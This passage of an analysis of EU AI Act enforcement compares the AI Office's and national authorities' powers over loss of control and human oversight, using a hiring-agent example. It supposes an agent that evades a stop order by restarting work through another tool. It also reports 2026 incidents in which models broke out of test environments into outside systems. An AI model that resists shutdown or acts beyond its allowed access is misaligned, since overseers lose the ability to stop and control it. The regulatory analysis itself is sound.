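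Even that company may struggle because, according to Gardhouse and colleagues, Article 14(4) assumes a kind of control that companies may be unable to provide for agents. They argue that someone must specify in advance which events should trigger an automatic kill switch, which is hard when an agent works in unfamiliar situations. Undoing an agent's actions requires a safe earlier state to return to, and some actions are irreversible.

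Nannini and colleagues take a stricter view of high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace, arguing that they cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. If they are right, the difficulty of overseeing such an agent is a reason to keep it off the market and does not excuse the provider from Article 14. An authority that gave more weight to the words "appropriate and proportionate" might be more lenient.

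### A model that passes in a system that fails

Suppose the AI developer tests its model for loss of control. It connects the model to tools, gives it long tasks and checks whether the model hides its actions or keeps working after an order to stop. Outside evaluators repeat some of the tests. The model obeys, the developer judges the remaining risk acceptable, and the AI Office finds no fault with the assessment.

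The software firm then turns its hiring assistant into an agent. Nannini and colleagues say recruitment agents typically screen CVs, rank candidates, schedule interviews and draft emails. The supermarket chain uses the assistant to process 3,000 applications over a weekend. On Monday a recruiter notices that the assistant has counted parental leave as missing experience, and presses the stop button.

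When the recruiter stops the assistant, it stops scoring applications at once, but a separate mail service still sends the 800 rejection emails already in its queue. The calendar contains interviews for 40 applicants who have not received an invitation, and the assistant has no record of which applications it had finished. The program has stopped, but the recruitment process is not in a safe state. Once the human oversight duties apply, a national authority could reasonably find that the design breaches Article 14.

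Both findings can be correct. The model followed every instruction, including the instruction to stop, and the fault is in how the software firm connected it to the mail service and the calendar. Retraining the model would not help, but the firm could fix the problem by holding rejections until a recruiter releases them and by recording each step so that someone can reverse it.

Conversely, a model with worrying results in its loss-of-control tests might power a simple assistant that has no access to tools and only shows scores to a recruiter. The assistant could satisfy Article 14 even if the AI Office objected to the model.

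The findings would be harder to reconcile if the model itself had caused the failure, for example if the assistant received the order to stop but restarted the job through another tool because it still had vacancies to fill. The recruiter's inability to halt it would again point to a breach of Article 14, and would also be evidence against the developer's claim that the model does not resist being stopped. One incident at a supermarket chain would not prove a systemic risk, but the AI Office would want to know about it. The Code requires developers to test models inside larger systems to catch such failures, although they cannot foresee every combination of tools their customers will build.

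### Where interpretations could diverge

In the example, two authorities apply different rules to different things. Authorities are inconsistent in the stricter sense when they read the same rule differently, or apply overlapping rules in ways that a company cannot satisfy together. For the control duties, such inconsistency is still mostly a prediction, because no authority can yet enforce the human oversight duties, so there are no decisions to compare.

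#### The AI Office and national authorities

Since the 2026 amendment, both the AI Office and national authorities have to interpret Article 14. For the AI developer's own hiring assistant, the AI Office might accept the developer's model evaluations as part of the evidence that people can oversee it. For the software firm's rival product, a national authority without such evaluations might focus on the interface the recruiter uses. Two similar products could then face different tests under the same article.

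No case shows that this has happened. The documented disagreements, such as Austria's and Germany's objections to the February draft, are about who supervises what, not what effective oversight means.

#### National authorities among themselves

Some indirect evidence comes from a study of 106 uses of AI, published in March 2023 by the appliedAI Initiative, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the experts who led the study could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of these uses under the Act's risk categories. If specialists cannot tell whether a system is high-risk, authorities in different states may well disagree, and the human oversight duties do not apply to a system that is not classed as high-risk.

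The study is limited evidence on control because it tested classification and did not examine what effective oversight requires. It also appeared more than a year before lawmakers adopted the Act, so the experts worked with draft rules. Uncertainty within one group of experts also does not show that authorities disagree.

Deckenbrunnen and colleagues cite surveys that link uncertainty about AI rules to uneven preparation and fragmented risk management. These findings also concern companies, not authorities. They argue that lawmakers cannot remove all uncertainty in advance, and that some of it is useful because companies and authorities learn what abstract requirements mean by working through cases. That is a fair point about new technology, but the uncertainty could leave an applicant unable to challenge a rejection that would have been open to challenge in a neighbouring country.

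The Act already allows some national differences. Article 14(5) normally requires two people to confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as facial recognition in a crowd, before the deployer acts on it. Member states can set that requirement aside in national law for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Article 2(11) also lets them give workers more protection than the Act does when employers use AI. A supermarket chain with staff in several countries could therefore face different rules even if every authority interpreted Article 14 the same way.

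#### AI authorities and sector regulators

The best evidence of different standards in this group is in the Act itself. A bank that complies with the governance rules in financial services law automatically meets the monitoring duty in Article 26(5). For regulated products such as medical devices, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where existing product law already gives equivalent or better protection, so that it can limit the AI Act's own requirements, including those on human oversight. In both cases, a regulator may judge control partly by rules that lawmakers did not write with AI in mind. It is still a prediction that these differences in the rules will lead to conflicting decisions.

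Hiring also involves data protection authorities. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

By analogy, a data protection authority might find that the assistant's scores effectively decide who gets an interview, because recruiters nearly always follow them. The AI Act authority might find that the software firm had given recruiters a clear and working override. The GDPR finding would concern how the chain makes decisions, and the AI Act finding how the firm designed its product. The findings would not conflict, because the chain could comply with both laws by making recruiters examine the applications properly, but it might reasonably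 feel it had received two different definitions of human control.

### What could align the interpretations

Several instruments could narrow these differences, and most of them do not bind anyone.

| Instrument | Issued by | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments on the meaning of the Act | Court of Justice | Yes |
| Common specifications | Commission | Partly: a provider must follow them or justify an equivalent solution |
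| Harmonised standards | European standards bodies | No, but following them gives a presumption of conformity |
| Guidelines | Commission | No, though they limit the Commission's own freedom to depart from them |
| Opinions and recommendations | AI Board | No |
| Guidance under Article 70(8) | National authorities | No |

#### The human oversight standard

A harmonised standard would probably have the most effect in everyday practice, because many providers will design their products around it. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are writing one through their joint committee on AI, but it is late. The Commission made its request in May 2023. CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*, an update from when the first of the standards was out for comment, reports that the Commission had stressed the urgency of the "long-overdue standards".

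The committee also reorganised the work. In the January 2026 drafts that Nannini and colleagues used, human oversight shared a document with logging and transparency. By March, human oversight and transparency had moved to a separate part, according to the Serbian standards institute ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). By the summer, human oversight had its own part, prEN 18229-3. The German standards institute DIN published that draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists the quality management standard as published and the human oversight standard as still under development.

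DIN has published the draft's table of contents, which lists clauses on several of the problems above. There are separate clauses for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output and for moving a system to a safe state. Others cover tests for automation bias, measures for the deployer to carry out, and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. The last clause suggests that the drafters have considered systems that act faster than people can follow. Such a clause could give the AI Office and national authorities a common way to assess the hiring agent's stop button.

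The standard may do less for deployers, since DIN describes it as primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It would help the software firm write instructions for the supermarket chain, but might not settle how thoroughly the chain must follow them. A standard can also leave hard judgements open. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the accuracy standard offers metrics and methods but no threshold for what is accurate enough.

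To save time, CEN and CENELEC have allowed some delayed drafts to go straight to publication after a positive vote, with a target of the end of 2026. A published standard gives providers a presumption of conformity only after the Commission has assessed it and cited it in the EU's *Official Journal*. In December 2026 providers can work from a draft, but it does not give them this presumption.

The drafting process has also drawn criticism. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the committee's members come largely from industry, and the Commission has refused to make the minutes widely available, citing data protection and copyright. European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness on 27 November 2026 in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

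When she opened that inquiry, the European Ombudsman also asked whether the Commission would replace deficient standards with common specifications, which it can adopt itself in a binding legal act. If the standards bodies failed to define effective oversight, the Commission could use these specifications to define it for all authorities. The drawback is that the Commission, which also enforces the rules, would then decide more of the technical detail.

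#### Guidelines, opinions and national guidance

In May 2026, the Commission published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the draft treats an AI system with many possible uses as high-risk unless the provider excludes high-risk uses throughout its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer would not be enough if the rest of the material contradicted it. The guidelines could resolve some of the uncertainty that the appliedAI study found, but they address whether the oversight duties apply, not what they require.

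Article 96 also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14. As of early 2026, Nannini and colleagues found nothing from the AI Office that specifically addressed agents, and the Commission's help desk described its own thinking on them as preliminary.

The Commission's guidelines constrain the AI Office more than they constrain national authorities. EU courts expect the Commission, and therefore the AI Office, to follow its own published guidelines or give good reasons for departing from them. In *Expedia* (2012), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that a Commission notice did not bind national competition authorities. If the same reasoning applies here, a national authority could read Article 14 more strictly than the guidelines do, but the AI Office would find that difficult.

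The AI Board's opinions and recommendations carry some political weight because member states sit on the Board, but an authority that disagrees may ignore them. Under Article 70(8), national authorities can also publish their own guidance, taking the Board's and the Commission's advice into account as appropriate. If the guidance concerns an area covered by other EU law, they must consult the authorities responsible for that law, as appropriate, which could help prevent conflicts with sector regulators. But 27 sets of national guidance could entrench differences, especially if authorities publish it before the standard is ready.

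#### The Court of Justice

Only the EU courts can settle what the Act means. A company that disputes a decision by the AI Office can challenge it before the EU's General Court and then appeal to the Court of Justice. A company that disputes a national authority's decision goes to a national court, which can ask the Court of Justice to interpret the Act. If no further appeal is possible, the national court must ask, with limited exceptions. In both cases, the Court of Justice's interpretation applies throughout the EU. The Court can also interpret harmonised standards, as it held in *James Elliott* (2016), a case about building materials.

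A judgment on effective oversight is unlikely before 2029. The duties for hiring systems start in December 2027, and an authority must then investigate a provider or deployer, reach a decision and defend it in court. References from national courts alone usually take more than a year. A case about loss of control could arrive sooner, because the AI Office can already enforce Article 55, but national authorities could not necessarily use it to decide how a recruiter should be able to stop a hiring assistant.

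## What can each authority do about a control failure, and what has it done so far?

The AI Office and the national authorities can both demand information, test AI, require changes, take products off the market and impose fines. The AI Office's powers depend on whether it is dealing with a model or a system, because different parts of the AI Act apply to each. By early December 2026 the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about models that broke into other organisations' systems, but it had not announced a formal investigation. No national authority had enforced the Act's human oversight duties, because they did not yet apply.

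### Three sets of powers

The AI Office's powers over models are in Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the AI Act. For the systems it supervises, the Office uses Articles 75a to 75d, which the 2026 amendment added. National authorities rely on Articles 74, 79 to 82 and 99, together with Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the general market surveillance law. Most of the AI Office's powers over systems also come from that law.

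| | AI Office over models | AI Office over systems | National authorities over systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Can request documentation and anything else it needs to assess compliance | Can ask by simple request or compel by decision, and can order a company to keep data | Can require documents, data and technical information |
| Testing | Can evaluate a model itself or through independent experts | Can test as national authorities do, and can order access to a system and explanations of it | Can test systems and examine the datasets behind high-risk ones |
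| Source code | Can request access for an evaluation | Same conditions as for national authorities | High-risk systems only, when other checks are not enough |
| Inspections | No power to enter premises | Can enter premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms | Can enter premises and inspect without notice |
| Corrective measures | Can request them | Can order them | Can order them |
| Withdrawal or recall | Can request it | Can order it | Can order it |
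| Binding commitments | Yes, on systemic risks | Yes | No EU procedure, though national law may have one |
| Maximum fine for breaching a control duty | €15 million or 3% of turnover | €15 million or 3% of turnover | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Maximum fine for misleading information | €15 million or 3% of turnover | €7.5 million or 1% of turnover | €7.5 million or 1% of turnover |
| Daily penalty | None | Up to 5% of average daily turnover | None in the Act, though national law may add one |

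The percentages refer to a company's worldwide turnover in the previous year. The limit is normally the higher of the two amounts, as WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, notes for models. An AI developer with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million for breaching its control duties. If it misled the AI Office, the limit would be €300 million in a case about its model and €100 million in a case about its hiring assistant.

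Smaller companies have lower maximum fines for AI systems, but not for models. Article 99 caps their fines at a fixed amount or a percentage of turnover, whichever is lower, so a software firm with a turnover of €20 million could be fined at most €600,000 (3%) for a hiring assistant that recruiters cannot override. Article 101, which covers model providers, has no such rule. If the firm modified a model so heavily that it became a model provider, it could be fined up to €15 million for the model, although the Commission would have to keep any fine proportionate.

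#### Requests to model providers

Under Article 93, the Commission "may request" that a model's provider take measures. This is closer to an order than the wording suggests, because Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply. However, the Commission cannot impose a daily penalty for continued non-compliance.

Article 93 also treats the loss-of-control duties oddly. According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, the official text on its help desk site, the Commission may request three kinds of measure:

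- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation and copyright;
- measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk;
- restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model.

The first item does not cover Article 55, the basis of the loss-of-control duties, so the Commission can ask a developer to add safeguards against loss of control only after evaluating the model and finding cause for serious concern. The third item has no such condition, so on paper the Commission could ask for a recall without an evaluation. It would struggle to defend that request as "necessary and appropriate", the general test in Article 93, if milder safeguards might have worked. The Commission can also fine a developer for breaching Article 55 without evaluating the model, and the prospect of a fine may persuade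 the developer to add the safeguards.

The effect of a recall depends on how the developer distributes the model. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can cut off customers in the EU. The software firm's hiring assistant would then stop working until the firm found another model. If the developer has published the model for anyone to download, it can remove its own files but cannot get back the copies other people have made.

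#### Simple requests and decisions

Article 75a lets the AI Office seek information about a system through a simple request or a decision. The company does not have to answer a simple request, but the Office can fine it if it gives incorrect or misleading information. A decision obliges the company to answer, and the answer must also be complete. The company can ask the Court of Justice to review the decision.

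Suppose the AI Office wants to know how often recruiters reject scores from the AI developer's hiring assistant. It might begin with a simple request, which is quicker and gives the developer less to challenge in court. If the developer ignored the request or sent only favourable figures, the Office could adopt a decision requiring the full records. It could also order the developer not to delete them.

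Daily penalties become available only at the second stage. Under Article 75c, the Office can impose them on a company that disobeys a decision requiring information, resists an investigation or inspection, breaks a binding commitment, or fails to carry out corrective action. Unlike a fine, which punishes past conduct, a daily penalty is meant to make the company comply.

The ceiling on daily penalties is badly worded. The text adopted by the European Parliament and Council sets it at 5% of "average daily income or worldwide annual turnover", based on the previous financial year and counted per day. The sensible reading is 5% of average daily turnover, which is about €1.4 million a day for a developer with an annual turnover of €10 billion. At that rate, the penalties would take about seven months to exceed the maximum fine of €300 million. But the wording could also be read as 5% of annual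 turnover for every day of delay, which would cost the same developer up to €500 million a day.

#### Commitments

A company can sometimes end a case by promising to change. If the AI developer offered to put a visible override button in its hiring assistant, the AI Office could make the promise binding and close the investigation. It could reopen the case if the developer broke the promise, the facts changed materially, or the developer had supplied wrong or incomplete information.

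Article 93 has a similar procedure for providers of systemic-risk models. Commitments could be useful for both sets of control duties, because the developer usually knows better than the authority which change would work. But an authority that accepts them closes the case without deciding whether the developer broke the law, so other companies learn less about what the duties require.

### The duty to act after a serious incident

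An authority must respond to a serious incident involving a high-risk system, but the Commission can choose whether to respond to one involving a model.

If a hiring assistant counts parental leave as missing experience in 2028, as in the earlier example, the error may count as a serious incident. Article 3 defines these to include malfunctions that lead to breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, such as the ban on sex discrimination. Article 73 would then require the software firm to report it, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The national authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report.

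The authority still has some choice. Article 73 refers to the general market surveillance law, which requires a product that presents a serious risk to be withdrawn or recalled if nothing else would remove the risk. The authority assesses how serious the risk is, and it may decide that a corrected version of the assistant is enough.

National authorities also have duties when there has been no serious incident. Under Article 79, if an authority finds that a risky system breaks the Act's rules, it must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system, normally within 15 working days. Article 82 covers systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous. If a company does not act, the authority must itself restrict the system.

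If another member state or the Commission objects to such a restriction, the Commission decides whether it is justified. If the Commission approves the restriction, all member states must restrict the system too, according to the text of Article 81 reproduced by Springlex (2024). One authority's finding about the software firm's stop button could therefore lead to the assistant being taken off the market throughout the EU.

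The AI Office has the same duty to respond when it supervises a high-risk system. The 2026 amendment directs incident reports on those systems to the Office and applies the seven-day rule to it, with the necessary adjustments. The Office must therefore respond if the AI developer's own hiring assistant causes a serious incident. It has no such duty if the developer's model causes one. Article 55 requires the developer to report a serious incident with a systemic-risk model without undue delay, but Articles 91 to 93 only allow the Commission to request information, evaluate the model or request measures, without requiring it to do so.

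There are good reasons to leave the Commission some choice. Thousands of products may depend on one model, so a hasty restriction could do more damage than the incident. Finding out why a model misbehaved may also take longer than seven days. But the Commission also promotes the European AI industry and may face pressure from foreign governments. Both could discourage it from acting, and it has no deadline for deciding. A duty to decide within a fixed period, and to publish reasons for not acting, would have reduced that problem without forcing the Commission to restrict anything.

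For now the difference exists only on paper, because no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027 at the earliest.

### Inspections and the use of force

The AI Office may enter the EU premises of a company whose system it supervises. Its officials can examine and copy records, question staff, and seal rooms or files for as long as the inspection requires. If the company refuses to let them in, the Office can fine it or impose a daily penalty.

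The Office cannot force entry itself. If anyone obstructs an inspection, Article 75a requires the national authority to help, and to call on the police where appropriate. If national law requires a court's permission, the Office must apply for it. The national judge checks that the planned measures are not arbitrary or excessive, but may not decide whether the inspection is necessary or demand the Office's case file. Only the Court of Justice can review the legality of the Office's decision.

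This arrangement is normal in EU law, since the Commission has no police force and works in much the same way in competition cases. But it means the AI Office's "exclusive" competence over a system depends on national help when a company is least cooperative. Delay could matter, because a company can delete records faster than officials can obtain a warrant.

In a case about a model, Articles 91 to 93 allow the Office to ask the developer for documents and access to the model, but not to enter the developer's premises to see how engineers supervise their tests. The inspection powers for systems apply only within the EU, and many leading developers do most of their research in the United States. The Office therefore depends heavily on what developers choose to show it, though they risk a fine if they withhold or misrepresent something.

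### The first requests for information

The European Commission says on its help desk site that its first tool of choice is "technical compliance dialogues" with model providers. It held such dialogues during the year before its enforcement powers began, and said it would continue and perhaps intensify them afterwards. It reserves formal powers, including requests to withdraw or recall a model, for cases where dialogue isn't enough.

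The first formal information requests went out on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the Commission's powers took effect. Two days later, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that they had gone to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, says providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. He contrasts the requests with the Commission's very cooperative approach during the first year, and he thinks the AI Office now expects providers to have checked which rules apply to them and prepared their documents.

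The requests were titled "Simple request for information". Under the rules for AI systems, that would mean the companies were free not to answer. But Article 91, which covers models, does not distinguish between simple requests and decisions, and *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that refusing a request is itself grounds for a fine. A model provider would therefore be unwise to assume from the title that answering is optional.

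Sending the same kind of request to more than 30 companies was a reasonable way to begin because the AI Office can compare the answers. If most developers of systemic-risk models test whether their models resist shutdown and one does not, the Office knows to look into that developer next. But the answers show only how developers describe their control over their models, and the Office has to check separately whether those descriptions are accurate.

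#### Complaints and whistleblowers

The AI Office also opened three reporting channels, described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026):

- a complaint tool, open to anyone, for alleged infringements by providers of AI systems that the AI Office supervises;
- a whistleblower tool for people who work with providers of AI systems or general-purpose models;
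- a channel for companies that build systems on a general-purpose model and want to report the model's provider.

In the running example, an applicant rejected by the AI developer's own hiring assistant could use the complaint tool, while one rejected by the software firm's assistant would complain to a national authority. The software firm could report the developer if the model repeatedly failed to stop when instructed. An engineer who saw the developer hide a failed shutdown test could use the whistleblower tool.

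The complaint tool does not cover models, so a member of the public who suspects that a developer has lost control of one has no dedicated way to report it, unless the problem also appears in a system that the AI Office supervises. This gap may not matter much, since developers hold most of the evidence about loss of control. That makes the whistleblower tool more important, especially as the Office cannot inspect a developer's premises in a case about a model.

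### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Google reported a similar incident involving three companies on 18 September, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

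The OpenAI incident is close to what the Code of Practice means by loss of control, because a model acted outside the limits its developer had set. The timing was also awkward for the EU, because the news broke only days before the Commission's enforcement powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

#### Who could act, and when

| Subject | In July 2026 | Since 2 August 2026 |
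|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models | Loss-of-control duties, but no authority with power to enforce them | AI Office |
| An agent built on those models, as an AI system | No human oversight duties | AI Office, but still no human oversight duties |
| Any personal data affected at Hugging Face | Data protection authorities | Data protection authorities |
| The break-in as a possible crime | Police and prosecutors | Police and prosecutors |

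The first two rows assume that the AI Act covers models and agents in testing, which lawyers dispute. If it does, the AI Office is responsible for both the models and any agent that OpenAI built on them, because the same company developed them. National AI authorities had no separate role in July and have gained none since, except to help the Office. Even if the human oversight duties had applied, they would probably not have covered this agent, because hacking exercises are not among the high-risk uses in Annex III.

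The Commission would also probably struggle to fine OpenAI for the July break-in, because it happened before the Commission's powers began on 2 August and EU law does not allow retroactive penalties. The Commission could still ask whether OpenAI's risk management was adequate after that date, including whether the company had corrected the weakness that the break-in revealed. It could also fine OpenAI for a misleading reply.

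#### How the Commission found out

Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped lead its negotiations on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. But Commission officials told reporters that both companies had informed the Commission privately before the incidents became public, according to a news report carried by the stock exchange operator Euronext. The officials did not say how long before.

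The two accounts may both be true, since the Commission can know about an incident before Parliament or national governments do. Benifei's complaint also points to a weakness in enforcement, because the authorities depend on developers to report their own failures. Under the Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, developers must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models within five days of learning about it. The deadline is of little use if a developer doesn't notice the breach or decides it wasn't serious.

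The scientific panel's experts raised the same worry in October, telling Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen that many incidents might go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of reporting by Euronews. They also warned that leading developers were building ever more powerful models with inadequate security and safety practices.

#### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

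The Commission moved from informal contact to formal questions in the autumn. By 9 October, it had demanded information from both companies about the incidents, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The AI Office did so because it considered the documents the companies had voluntarily disclosed insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

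In November, a Commission spokesperson said the questions were about how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to the news site Rapporteur, whose article Uuk summarises. That last question may be the most important for control, because if developers can no longer follow what their models are doing, they may not notice the next escape until an outside organisation complains.

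On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (both reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December, no investigation, finding or fine had been announced.

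The AI Office took about two months from receiving its powers to sending questions about specific incidents, which is quick for a new regulator with an untested law. But four months without an investigation is a long time given how fast developers release new models. Uuk describes an open letter in which The Future Society and other civil society groups call on the Commission to use all its powers, from evaluations to market removal and fines. They also want the EU to check what developers tell it, for instance about evaluation results.

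#### Does the Act cover models in testing?

The Commission may have to show that the AI Act applies to the incidents before it can fine either company over them. The incidents happened during tests, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of AI systems and models before they go on the market or into service.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to development and testing. Bot Mutiny quotes him calling it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a developer has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. He thinks lawmakers never envisaged such escapes.

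A Commission official, speaking anonymously, agreed that the AI Office would not enforce the Act during the testing phase. But the official argued that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case, which also affected EU customers. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison explains why someone should be able to act, but it does not fit the Act's definitions very well, so Scannell has the better argument on this point. A company places a model on the market by supplying it for distribution or use in the course of business, and OpenAI did not supply anything to Hugging Face when its models broke in.

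The Commission can also argue from Article 55, which requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks that may stem from the "development" of those models, as well as from their sale and use. This argument does not require treating an escape as a product launch. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If a company already sells a systemic-risk model in the EU, poor control over its tests could show that it is not meeting its Article 55 duties.

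This argument is stronger if the model in the test was already on the EU market, because the testing exemption in Article 2(8) covers only activity before a model reaches that market. Stan reported that one of the two OpenAI models was Sol, the company's flagship. If OpenAI was already selling that version in the EU, it would have more difficulty using the exemption for Sol than for an unreleased model. For an unreleased model, a court would have to decide how far the word "development" in Article 55 limits the exemption, and it could rule either way.

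Whether the Act applies before release matters beyond these two companies, because a developer can lose control of a model while still testing what it can do. If the Act applies only after release, the AI Office could supervise the released model but would have no authority over the tests in which it first escaped.

#### What an investigation could establish

If the Commission opens an investigation, its powers over models may be poorly suited to the problem. An evaluation under Article 92 could show whether a model tends to break out of restricted environments. It would show less about how well OpenAI had built and monitored its test environment, which may be where the failure lay. An official would probably want to see that environment and talk to the engineers, but Articles 91 to 93 do not allow inspections.

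The AI Office could inspect OpenAI's premises in the EU if it had a reason to investigate one of the company's systems, such as a hiring assistant built on OpenAI's own model. Article 75a lets the Office use what it finds only for the purposes of the AI Act, which include enforcing the rules on models. But the Office could hardly invent a case about a system just to look for evidence about a model, and a court might exclude the evidence if it did. More realistically, the Office could ask OpenAI for internal logs and reports on the incident and fine the company if its answers are false or incomplete.

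### The record of national authorities

No national authority has taken action on human oversight under the Act, since none can do so yet. For the systems they supervise, national authorities already enforce the Act's prohibitions and its transparency rules, such as the rule that a chatbot must tell people they are dealing with AI. Uuk reports that member states discussed their experience with market surveillance and prohibited practices at the AI Board's meeting on 18 November, but mentions no individual case. The prohibitions and transparency rules could lead to the first national decisions under the Act, but those decisions would provide little evidence of whether a person can effectively overrule a machine.

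The nearest national precedents come from data protection law. In 2021 Italy's data protection authority fined the food delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million over how it managed its riders, whose work an algorithm helped to allocate, and ordered it to change its practices. Among other failings, the company had not given riders a proper way to obtain human intervention or contest automated decisions. The case shows that a national regulator can examine an algorithm used at work and demand more human involvement, but the authority applied the GDPR and did not have to decide what Article 14 of the AI Act requires of a system's design.

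## What happens when a case needs both authorities?

When an AI system fails because of the model inside it, the national authority that supervises the system may need evidence or action that only the AI Office can provide. The AI Act gives national authorities several ways to ask for this, two of which oblige the AI Office to answer by a deadline. The Office still decides which information is relevant and whether to act. National authorities must also help the AI Office with its investigations into systems.

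### How national authorities can involve the AI Office

| Provision | When a national authority can use it | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 75(3) | It cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model | 30 days | The information that the AI Office considers relevant |
| Article 88(2) | It needs the Commission's powers over models to do its own job | None | The Commission may use those powers |
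| Article 75(2a) | It has "well-founded and sufficient reasons" to suspect a breach involving a system that the AI Office supervises | Four months | The AI Office says whether it will act, or why not |
| Article 75a(2) | It has "reason to suspect" such a breach | None | No reply required |
| Article 75(2) | It has sufficient reason to think that a general-purpose system with a high-risk use breaks the rules | None | A compliance evaluation in cooperation with the AI Office |
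| Article 74(11) | A category of high-risk systems presents a serious risk in at least two member states | None | A possible joint investigation |

Article 75(3) is likely to matter most for human oversight. A national authority can question the start-up that makes a hiring agent, but the developer of the underlying model has the results of tests on whether the model stops when told to. The authority must first make "all appropriate efforts" to get the information itself. The obvious way is through the start-up, because Article 25(4) requires the developer and the start-up to agree in writing what information and technical access the start-up will receive. The official text of the 2026 amendment adds this duty to those whose breach can lead to a fine. That may give national authorities some direct leverage over model developers, since the Commission's exclusive power over models covers only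 the Act's separate chapter on models.

Lawmakers borrowed the 30-day procedure from the general market surveillance law, under which an authority in one member state can ask one in another for information about a product. The preamble to the AI Act, as reproduced by Springlex, applies that law's rules on cross-border assistance to requests for information about models. Under those rules, an authority that receives a request must investigate if it does not already have the information. It may refuse if the requesting authority has not shown that the information is necessary, or if answering would substantially impair its own work. If these grounds also apply to the AI Office, it could refuse a request because it was too busy, but it would have to justify the refusal.

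Article 88(2) goes further by letting a national authority ask the Commission to evaluate a model or to request changes to it. The request must be necessary and proportionate, and the Commission does not have to grant it or reply. A request may also achieve little if the model does not pose systemic risk, because the loss-of-control duties apply only to systemic-risk models.

Article 75(2) covers systems such as a general chatbot that an employer could use directly to rank applicants. If a national authority suspects that such a system breaks the rules, it must cooperate with the AI Office on an evaluation and inform the AI Board and the other national authorities. The 2026 amendment put chatbots from the model's own developer under the AI Office, so Article 75(2) now matters mainly for chatbots that companies build on another developer's model.

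Article 74(11) allows national authorities and the Commission to propose joint investigations, and requires the AI Office to help coordinate them. Nobody has to accept a proposal, and a joint investigation does not give any authority new powers over companies the others supervise. But it could stop several authorities from sending the same start-up different sets of questions.

#### Formal and informal requests about a system

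Articles 75(2a) and 75a(2) both let a national authority ask the AI Office to "assess the matter" when it suspects a breach involving a system under the Office's supervision. To make a formal request under Article 75(2a), the authority must go through its member state's single point of contact, name the company, describe the facts and identify the provisions the company may have broken. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request and answer within four months. Article 75a(2) requires only a reason to suspect a breach and sets no rules on the form of the request or the reply.

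An authority with a single complaint about the AI developer's own hiring assistant might start with an informal request and send a formal one after gathering logs from several employers. The four-month deadline would run only from the formal request. The Act does not say who decides whether an authority's reasons are well-founded and sufficient, so the AI Office could treat a weak formal request as an informal one and ignore the deadline. A national authority can reduce that risk by citing Article 75(2a) in its request and including everything the article lists.

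The four-month limit also covers only the decision whether to act. The AI Office could announce on the last day that it intends to use its powers, and then take two years to finish. In the meantime, it must report major developments to the single point of contact. According to the preamble adopted by the European Parliament and Council, these include decisions to open proceedings, impose a fine, or withdraw or recall the system.

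Article 75(2a) also contains a wrong cross-reference. It requires the national authority to assist the AI Office "in accordance with paragraph 1a", but paragraph 1a is about incident reports, and the duty to assist is in paragraph 1b. The error appears in the official text and in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75*, an unofficial online version. The duty to assist was in paragraph 1a in a 2026 draft from the Council of the EU and in a later Council compromise text, so lawmakers probably renumbered the paragraphs at the end and missed the reference. The mistake should have little effect, because paragraph 1b requires national authorities to assist the AI Office regardless of the reference.

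### What the AI Office owes national authorities, and what they owe it

The 2026 amendment also created duties in the other direction, all of them about systems that the AI Office supervises.

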